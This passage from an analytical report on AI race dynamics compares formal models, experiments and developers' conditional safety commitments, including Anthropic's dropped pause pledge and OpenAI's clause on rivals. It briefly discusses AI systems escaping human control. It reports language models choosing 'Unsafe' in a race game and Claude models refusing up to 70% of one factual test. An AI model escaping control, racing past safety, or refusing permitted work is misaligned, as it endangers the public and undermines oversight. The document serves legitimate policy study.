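Similar technologies can encourage early release, because a head start is only valuable if the rival also has a safe product that could take customers later. Suppose each firm's product has an 80% chance of being safe. Both are safe 64% of the time if their risks are unrelated, but 80% of the time if they share all the same flaws, so a head start is valuable more often. But similarity can also encourage waiting, because each firm can learn more about its own product from the other's release. Which effect is larger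 depends partly on how good the firms' own tests are.

This seems to conflict with Gan's result that sharing technology slows a race, but Gan assumes sharing so complete that nobody can have a head start. Choi and colleagues assume that the products are alike but the first to market still gains. Microsoft's licence is closer to what Choi and colleagues describe, since it could make the two companies' products fail in the same ways while leaving them to compete over customers. The same is true of a developer that builds its products on another company's model.

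Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. That is reasonable for many faulty products but not for a system that has escaped human control, so their model fits everyday releases better than the release of a superintelligence.

### How the contract terms fit the models

Some deal terms need interpretation before they fit these models. The AGI clause let OpenAI keep more of the gains from AGI, which amounts to a larger prize. In Gan's model, cutting the prize from 50% to 25% of the developers' gains lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 49%. The clause affected only one developer's prize and one partner's claims on it, so its real effect must have been far smaller.

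For a developer that might run out of cash, a large compute commitment most closely resembles greater impatience in the models, meaning a higher discount rate. In Gan's formula with three developers, for every 0.25 points added to the monthly discount rate, a racing developer requires an extra 0.75 points of reduction in danger before it will wait another month.

The effect of exclusive hosting is harder to determine. If customers can easily move between developers, a head start is more valuable because a slightly better model wins more business immediately. But it is also less valuable because the developer can lose that business just as quickly when a rival catches up. Which effect is larger matters a lot, because halving κ in Gan's model lowers the risk to 49%, while doubling it raises the risk to 81%.

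The table shows whether each term, while in force, would raise or lower the risk. Ending the term would have the opposite effect.

| Contract term | What it changes in the models | Predicted effect on risk | Do the models agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a partner's AGI research | Fewer developers | Lower for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Gan, and usually for Armstrong and colleagues; slightly higher for Polborn if at least two developers remain | No |
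| Licence to models and methods | More similar technology | Lower for Gan if everyone shares everything at once; often higher for Choi and colleagues if head starts remain | No |
| Access to a developer's internal models and staff | More knowledge of a rival | Usually higher for Armstrong and colleagues; lower for Fudenberg and Koh | No |
| AGI clause | Larger prize for the developer | Higher for Gan and Polborn | Yes |
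| Exclusive supplier of training compute | Fewer resources for the developer, if the supplier can't meet its needs | Higher with few firms, lower with many, for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Only one model covers it |
| Exclusive hosting and sale | Value of a head start | Unclear | No model covers it directly |
| Investment by a supplier | More resources for the developer | Lower with few firms, higher with many, for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Only one model covers it |
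| Shares in a rival | Less to gain by beating that rival | Lower in the simple model above, and for Armstrong and colleagues if shares reduce enmity | Yes |
| Compute commitment | Greater impatience | Higher for Gan and Fudenberg and Koh | Yes |

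## What has been observed about competition and safety

Most formal models of an AI race assume that developers work out how much risk is worth taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed how people behaved in a simplified race. The other evidence comes from AI companies, which sometimes name their rivals as a reason for changing a safety policy.

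### An experiment with human players

The 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs. Each ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more points in the round itself, whatever the rival did:

| Own choice | Points if the rival is safe | Points if the rival is unsafe |
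|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split them.

Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

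In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two companies that always play safe each get 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, or 59 in total. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it wins the race with 110.4 points but has a 10% risk of losing them, so its expected score is about 99. Its rival gets 8.6. Even in the most dangerous version, one unsafe choice raised a company's expected score by about 40 points if the rival did not respond.

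Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose more safely than those facing 60%, and people who took more risks in a separate gambling task did not choose the Unsafe option more often.

The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Participants who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not reduce the odds.

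The rival's last move had a clearer effect. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 65%.

The game's rules may explain much of the difference between leading and trailing players. Trailing players had little to lose, because only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback. In a real catastrophe, the losing developers could die along with everyone else, which gives them a reason for caution that the participants lacked.

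The participants also don't seem to have calculated very carefully. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players gradually copy strategies that earn more. With strong copying, it predicts that players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at the lowest risk and 2% at the highest. The participants often chose Unsafe even at the highest risk. The model matches their behaviour only if copying is so weak that a player would adopt a strategy worth 50 extra points just 62% of the time.

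Every race had two companies and the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether a third company or a more valuable prize would have made people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment did not vary that pressure.

### Language models in the same race

A follow-up by a larger team, which included both of them, gave the game to language models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds:

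| Player | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average came closest to the human rate, but the model behaved differently from people. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of what people did, whereas nothing predicted the model's choices well.

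Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, which are more relevant to the effect of adding a developer. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, similar to the human pattern. Describing the company's executive in the prompt as very willing to take risks affected the model's choices more than its position in the race did. With that description, the order reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

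The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to mean much. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Newer models may do better.

Neither experiment can show how a company would behave. Developers answer to boards, customers and courts, and they can negotiate with each other, which the players could not do. At most, the human experiment makes it more plausible that one developer's risk-taking encourages another's.

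### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened an important safety promise and cited competition as one of its reasons. In 2023, it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

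The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The third version (2026) went much further. It separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry, of which it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

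Anthropic called this a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but it changed the policy because it expected the problem.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

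In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave more space to other reasons:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that was not strong evidence of real danger, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
- Governments had become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety.
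- Some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

The last reason would have applied even without a close rival. Under the old promise, Anthropic might have had to stop for years, waiting for security that nobody knew how to provide. Rivals made such a pause more damaging, because customers and researchers could go elsewhere. Competition is also a more flattering explanation than a wish to keep growing. Rivalry was probably a real reason for the change, but these statements don't show whether Anthropic would have kept the promise without it.

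Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could greatly accelerate AI research. Whether the promise applies depends on how Anthropic compares with its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until its lead is gone |
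| Every competitor at or near this level has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race is especially dangerous, and Anthropic's commitments are now weakest in that situation. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps this wording, which is a statement of intent that the company could choose not to follow.

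Anthropic's promises to delay are less likely to apply when it has more competitors. The first applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second applies only if it has strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor at or near that level. If each competitor independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all of them did would be 51% with three competitors and 33% with five. If Microsoft's own models reach this level, Anthropic will also need evidence about Microsoft's safeguards.

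### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

OpenAI has kept its requirements but allows itself to lower them in response to a competitor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also:

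- conclude that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- announce publicly that it is making the change
- keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to prove it

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* includes a sentence ending "we may adjust our requirements", followed by conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line, which sounds more permissive without the conditions.

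There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If anyone can already use a rival's unguarded model to plan an attack, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same request, and it may lose legitimate customers because its safeguards get in their way too.

The argument works for misuse but much less well for loss of control. An attacker needs only one model, so a second unguarded model adds little risk. But each system that might escape its developer's control adds a new danger, even if a rival has already built one. In that case, OpenAI would find it hard to show that weaker safeguards didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

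The clause could also spread one developer's low standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases a model that blocks 50%. If OpenAI could argue that the extra harm was small, it could go down to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with a similar clause could do the same. No developer would fall below 50%, but most could end up close to it. With more developers, it is more likely that one sets a very low standard, which is also why the least careful developer matters so much in Polborn's model.

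Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in it might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction in safeguards under its clause, and in 2026 it strengthened them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, attributes this to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, which required stronger safeguards.

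*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra compute needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. A developer with a fixed supply of compute would have about five sixths of it left for other work. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, and may or may not keep the clause on rivals.

OpenAI also says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt it competitively. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an AI-assisted article from December 2026, attributes this to OpenAI's 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*. In that post, Altman and Brockman also wrote that competition "drives progress" and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

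OpenAI faced much the same competitors in August as Anthropic had in February, yet it slowed down without waiting for them to do the same, so competition doesn't make caution impossible. But OpenAI acted after a security incident, when the danger was easy to see and another failure could have damaged its business. A developer may find it much harder to pause over a risk that nobody has yet experienced.

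### The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

As part of their partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint deployment safety board to review powerful models before either company deployed them. In June 2024, The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

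Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that small tests had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

Microsoft was eager to challenge Google in search, so rivalry may have played a part. A product team may also have thought the test was too small to need approval. Either way, Microsoft could run the model on its own computers, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for nearly all of its computing power. A board of this kind works only if the partner that controls the computers chooses to wait for the board's approval.

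Neither company seems to have said publicly whether the board still exists. If it does, it has no obvious authority over the models Microsoft now builds for itself, or over how Amazon and Google offer OpenAI's models to their customers.

### Microsoft before and after October 2025

The end of the ban on Microsoft's AGI research seems to offer a natural test of whether competition weakens safety. If it does, Microsoft's policies and published tests might have become less strict after the company joined the race.

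Microsoft's safety practices before and after October 2025 are hard to compare because it had no frontier model of its own before then. It had already published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models in February 2025, so the policy was not a result of its new freedom. If Microsoft now runs more safety tests than it did before, that may only be because its models can do more. If it runs fewer, the new team may still be developing its methods.

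Microsoft did acknowledge the pressure as soon as it was free. Suleyman (2025) wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the post that introduced the new team, that safety decisions come "in environments of immense competitive pressure" and that less safe systems might develop faster. He promised to favour systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with real limits on their autonomy, but he named no level of capability at which Microsoft would stop. MAI-Thinking-1 and the models that followed it are not yet enough to show a trend. Better evidence would be a record, over several frontier models, of how long Microsoft tested each one, who else tested it and whether the results ever delayed a release.

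Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than four months after Microsoft announced its team. The timing suggests that the announcement may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic did not mention Microsoft in its published reasons. Microsoft was also well behind the frontier at the time, and OpenAI and Google were much closer competitors.

### Where competition has improved safety

Competition can also push developers to copy each other's precautions. Anthropic hoped its 2023 safety policy would start a "race to the top", and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's.

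Governments also pressed developers to publish safety policies. Britain asked the leading developers to do so before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at the Seoul summit the following May. Anthropic's example probably helped by showing what such a policy could look like, and it could equally help a developer that now wants to make its promises conditional.

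Customers give developers another reason to be careful, but mainly about harm to the customers themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a product's buyers from those that harm outsiders. A business whose AI agent deletes its files can move to a competitor, so developers lose sales if their products are unreliable. The victims of a pandemic that someone planned with an AI model may never have bought anything from its developer, in which case they can't switch to a competitor. A developer can also owe far more for a catastrophe than it could pay, so the threat of being sued deters it less. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and argues for compulsory insurance, but the distinction doesn't depend on that argument.

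Businesses want AI agents that follow instructions and don't deceive them, and research on building such agents may also reduce the risk of losing control of a much more capable system. Customers have less reason to pay for safeguards against misuse by other people, especially if those safeguards sometimes block their own legitimate requests.

Competitors can also be good at finding faults in each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more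 mistakes.

OpenAI and Anthropic each learned about weaknesses that their own tests might have missed, and each had a reputation to protect when the other published its results. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could not have stopped their release. Rivalry also limited the cooperation. In late July, about four weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over alleged breaches of its terms of use, though it said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety testing.

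## Arguments over whether fewer developers would be safer

Much of the debate over whether fewer developers would be safer rests on general arguments about power, caution and rivalry, because neither the formal models nor the companies' conduct settles the question. Most participants agree that competition makes developers hurry, but they disagree about how a developer would behave without close rivals, and about whether a careful company does more good by joining the race or staying out.

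### Arguments for fewer developers

Safety work takes time, and a developer that expects a rival to release first will spend less time on it. Even people who run AI developers accept this. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Altman calling the rivalry between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and "a bad thing". Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investors as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

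But most of the pressure to hurry comes from the closest rival. A developer that is two years behind gives the leaders little reason to skip a test. Each new developer also adds less risk as the field grows. In the simple model with equal developers, a third one adds 17 percentage points to the risk and a seventh adds about two. The argument that fewer developers would be safer is therefore much stronger when comparing one developer with three than when comparing six with seven.

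A second reason to want a small field is that a developer with a secure lead can pause for safety work without falling behind. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. A one-month lead would allow a month without capability research, or two months at half speed, before a rival caught up.

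A longer lead would help only if the leader used it to improve safety. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Outsiders have few ways to hold the company to this promise. A trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, but according to NPR, the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and objects to letting him set the pace.

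Fewer developers should also be easier to monitor and hold to agreements. Three developers that watch one another have three relationships to manage, while seven have 21. Suleyman supplies a premise for this argument in his essay on "humanist superintelligence", though he doesn't conclude that fewer developers would be safer. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee safety, and that "every commercial lab, every start up, every government" will have to keep such systems under control forever. If all of them must succeed, it helps to have fewer of them.

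An outside inspector would reduce those 21 relationships to seven, so monitoring seven developers may be feasible. A government may also find it harder to restrain one huge company than any one of several smaller ones. If a country's banks, hospitals and army all depend on the same developer, the regulator can't credibly threaten to shut that developer down.

### Arguments for more developers

The most common objection to having few developers is that it concentrates power. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warning of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Rivals limit what such a company can charge and what conditions it can impose.

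They may not limit it for long, however, if the first developer to reach superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. Competition beforehand would then affect who gets the power but wouldn't keep it divided. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly argues that at most one country can win such a race, and that humanity could also lose control of the AI altogether.

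A lone developer would also be a single point of failure. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The restriction lasted until 30 June, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Customers with a second supplier could keep working.

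Whether extra developers help depends on the kind of failure. Suppose that each has an independent 10% chance of failing. Three developers protect against an outage much better than one, because all three fail only 0.1% of the time. But if the failure is an irreversible loss of control, a single one is enough to cause a catastrophe, and the chance of at least one such failure rises from 10% with one developer to 27% with three and 47% with six. People who cite resilience as a reason for more developers usually have outages in mind, rather than the loss of control that worries people who fear superintelligence.

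Rivals can also expose one another's faults, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models, but so can critics who have no frontier model of their own. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it switched some users who were trying to build their own AI to a weaker model. After researchers complained, Anthropic agreed within days to show users when this happened (Fortune, 2026). Independent evaluators with access to a developer's internal models could find more faults than a rival that sees only the public product.

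One of those critics, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, proposed a rule that would strengthen the followers. The developer with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, but a follower could use the best model to build a better one. The new leader would have to stop using its own model for frontier research, and the old leader could use that model to overtake it. The rule would keep the leading developers close together, which protects against concentrated power but removes any lead that a careful developer might have used to work on safety.

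More developers might also try more approaches to safety. Suleyman expects the specialised systems he has promised to be easier to control than one system that can do everything. His main example is a medical system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases, while human doctors solved about 20% at best. But Microsoft didn't need to enter the race to try this approach. Suleyman published the 85% figure nine days after the new contract, so Microsoft must have done most or all of the work while the ban on AGI research still applied.

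Competition may also reduce the variety of model designs. Microsoft has since trained MAI-Base-2, a large general-purpose model, much as its rivals do, because customers want models that can handle many kinds of work. If a safer design drives customers away, a developer won't keep using it for long unless other developers have to adopt it too.

Finally, customers and governments can leave a careless supplier if there are others to choose from. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, a summary of Axios reporting, says that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts after it refused demands from the Pentagon. Some people evidently liked that the company kept its limits. But the Pentagon was a customer too, and a buyer that dislikes a developer's limits can look for a supplier with fewer. So more choice makes developers safer only if most of the money comes from buyers who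 want more safety.

The Internet Governance Project argues more generally that AI is part of a global digital economy in which competition and specialisation seem to benefit societies overall. That is a good argument for more developers if AI is like other software. But it doesn't address what to do if a single developer's mistake could kill people who never bought its product, a danger the group is openly sceptical of.

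### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's founders accepted that racing is dangerous and started a frontier developer anyway. In Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, former employees say the seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. The argument for competing needs four premises:

- Other companies will build superintelligence whether or not the careful company takes part.
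- The careful company really is more careful than they are.
- A position at the frontier lets it improve their practices, or the law.
- Those improvements outweigh the extra hurry that its presence causes.

Amodei has argued for most of these. In an essay quoted by NPR, he wrote that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In October 2026, he replied to a critical list by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, saying that a company can pull the industry towards better practice much more effectively from the frontier (reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin's list included a blunter comment from Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei agreed the company could have handled better.

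Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic has made as evidence that it is careful. It supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was politically unpopular, and it blocks many biological requests because of worrying test results. Constantin (2026) adds in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic turned away Chinese-controlled companies and held back its Mythos model for four months. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's examples were large sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. Holding back a release also doesn't necessarily slow research, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

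In the example with independent failures, three developers that each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe produce a total risk of 27%. A careful fourth developer with a 4% chance raises the total to 30%. To bring it back to 27%, the entrant would have to cut each rival's risk to about 8.8%. That is a fairly small improvement, and a company that helped to spread safety policies across the industry might have achieved it. But if the entrant makes its rivals hurry and their risk rises to 11% each, the total becomes 32%.

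CA23, who opposes Anthropic's strategy, accepts that the company has probably improved some competitors' practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. The dispute is mostly about how much Anthropic has sped up the race. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders initially gave investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. A company that stayed slightly behind would put less pressure on the leading developers. Anthropic now competes for first place, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's estimate that the company develops AI twice as fast as it did a year earlier.

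Every developer can also claim to be more careful than its rivals. OpenAI's founders wanted to keep AGI out of any one person's control, Anthropic's founders left because they distrusted OpenAI, and Suleyman presents Microsoft's team as a more humane alternative. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Fortune (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. If several companies reason this way, at most one can be right that it is the most careful, and all of them add to the race.

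Suleyman's version has a further difficulty, because he rejects talk of a race yet calls the possible speed advantage of less safe systems "a collective action problem". If he is right, Microsoft will fall behind whenever caution slows it down, and its good intentions won't change what other developers do. He says the remedy is coordination between companies and governments. That is a reason for Microsoft to take part in negotiations, which it could have done without building superintelligence, though other developers might have paid it less attention.

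Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, doubts that the companies were as trapped as they suggest. According to Atlas Daily, Tegmark said they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Anthropic can point to SB 53 in reply. Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

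### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic is trying to be first to build self-improving AI, even though it has warned that people could lose control of such systems or that a few people could use them to gain too much power. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its promises. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

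The signatories include Nobel laureates, several Fields medallists, founders of groups that want to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Some run AI companies. Their agreement is striking, but they can't all want the same remedy. Presumably, those who want a pause would like fewer frontier developers, while those who advocate open models would like many more. The statement is a judgement on one company and doesn't specify how many developers there should be.

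The Center made three specific charges, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while offering it to investors as an advantage | Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it | Anthropic's prospectus also tells investors that advanced AI could be catastrophic |
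| It weakened its safety policy | It dropped its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026 | It announced the change openly, so the statement's word "quietly" fits badly |
| It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills | Its draft federal bill would have overridden parts of state law | Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of SB 53 |

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. This defends Anthropic's reasons for competing but doesn't answer the first charge, since a company can set a good example with its products and still speed up the technology it fears most. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later promise to take as long as necessary,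 and investors have more reason to rely on the prospectus than on a speech.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful developer, because the leading company is the most likely to build a dangerous system first. Mowshowitz accepts that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". On the published evidence, that seems a fair description of Anthropic.

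### Whether there is a race to win

All of these arguments would change if nobody could win the race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a paper by two law professors about the United States and China, argues that AI has no finish line and that leads don't last. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining how it worked. Competitors could still see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

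Knowledge also spreads through distillation and when researchers change jobs. Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers collecting training material. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader that speeds up therefore speeds up its competitors too. That makes it harder for the leader to build a long lead and use the time to work on safety. It also weakens the commercial case for hurrying, because customers can switch to a similar, cheaper model.

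In some technologies, the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. The makers of both rely on factories and manufacturing skill that rivals can't copy from a paper. Frontier AI is partly similar because a follower still needs chips and electricity, so a lead in compute is easier to keep than a lead in methods.

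The most important exception may be AI that improves itself. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to slow it down, so that followers catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. But the faster capability grows, the further behind a follower is with the same delay. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, a leader three months ahead is 19% more capable than the follower, but if it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. Nobody knows how fast capability would grow or what the leader could do with its advantage before the follower caught up, and whether there is a race to win depends on both.

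Even without a finish line, companies would still compete for next year's customers, and believing in the race can keep it going. Arbel and Tokson warn that each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, which then invests more. Rendall and colleagues write that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, Amodei's premise that authoritarian powers would otherwise get there first is weaker than it sounds, at least for now. But acting on that premise could make it true by prompting China to invest more.

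### What decides the Microsoft case

Microsoft's release from its ban on AGI research added a large, rich developer to a field that already had several. This makes the effect on safety hard to judge, and each argument depends on a different fact about Microsoft.

| Argument | What would have to be true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rivals leave less time for safety | Microsoft is close enough to make the leaders hurry | Its best base model is about a generation behind OpenAI's |
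| A secure lead allows caution | The ban protected somebody's lead | Google and Anthropic were already close to OpenAI |
| Fewer developers are easier to bind | One more developer makes oversight much harder | Regulators already had at least six large American developers to watch, and Microsoft had published a safety framework |
| Rivals prevent concentrated power | Microsoft takes power from a dominant developer | No developer was dominant, and Microsoft was already one of the world's largest companies |
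| Rivals expose faults | Microsoft publishes what it finds | It compared its models with OpenAI's in confidence |
| More approaches get a trial | Microsoft keeps to narrow, limited systems | It has also built a large general-purpose model |
| Customers can switch | Microsoft offers a safer choice than they had | It has mostly promoted its coding models on quality and price |
| A careful entrant improves the others | Microsoft is more careful, and rivals copy it | It has released too few advanced models to tell |
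| Leads don't last | The ban could only delay Microsoft | It nearly caught up within about a year |

The benefits of more competition look small here. Customers could already choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and under the old contract Microsoft could have criticised its rivals or developed narrow medical systems. The harm also looks small so far, because the leaders were already racing one another and Microsoft hasn't overtaken any of them.

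If the ban had continued, Microsoft could have rented its chips to OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which wanted more compute, and the leaders would then have moved faster. The chips used to train MAI-Base-2 would have made only a modest difference. If each of the roughly 16,000 chips needed two kilowatts, the run used about 32 megawatts, around a tenth of what Anthropic rented at a single SpaceX data centre in May 2026. Microsoft's later runs may be much larger.

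The release could still matter, depending on how close Microsoft gets to the leading developers and how careful it is once it gets there. If it catches up and takes the same precautions as they do, it adds another system that might escape control and gives everyone another reason to hurry. It would make the race safer only if it gave up speed for safety in a way its rivals could see, and they followed. In his essay, Suleyman promises something like that sacrifice of speed, but Microsoft has not yet had a frontier model with which to show it would keep the promise.

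## Agreements among rivals to slow down

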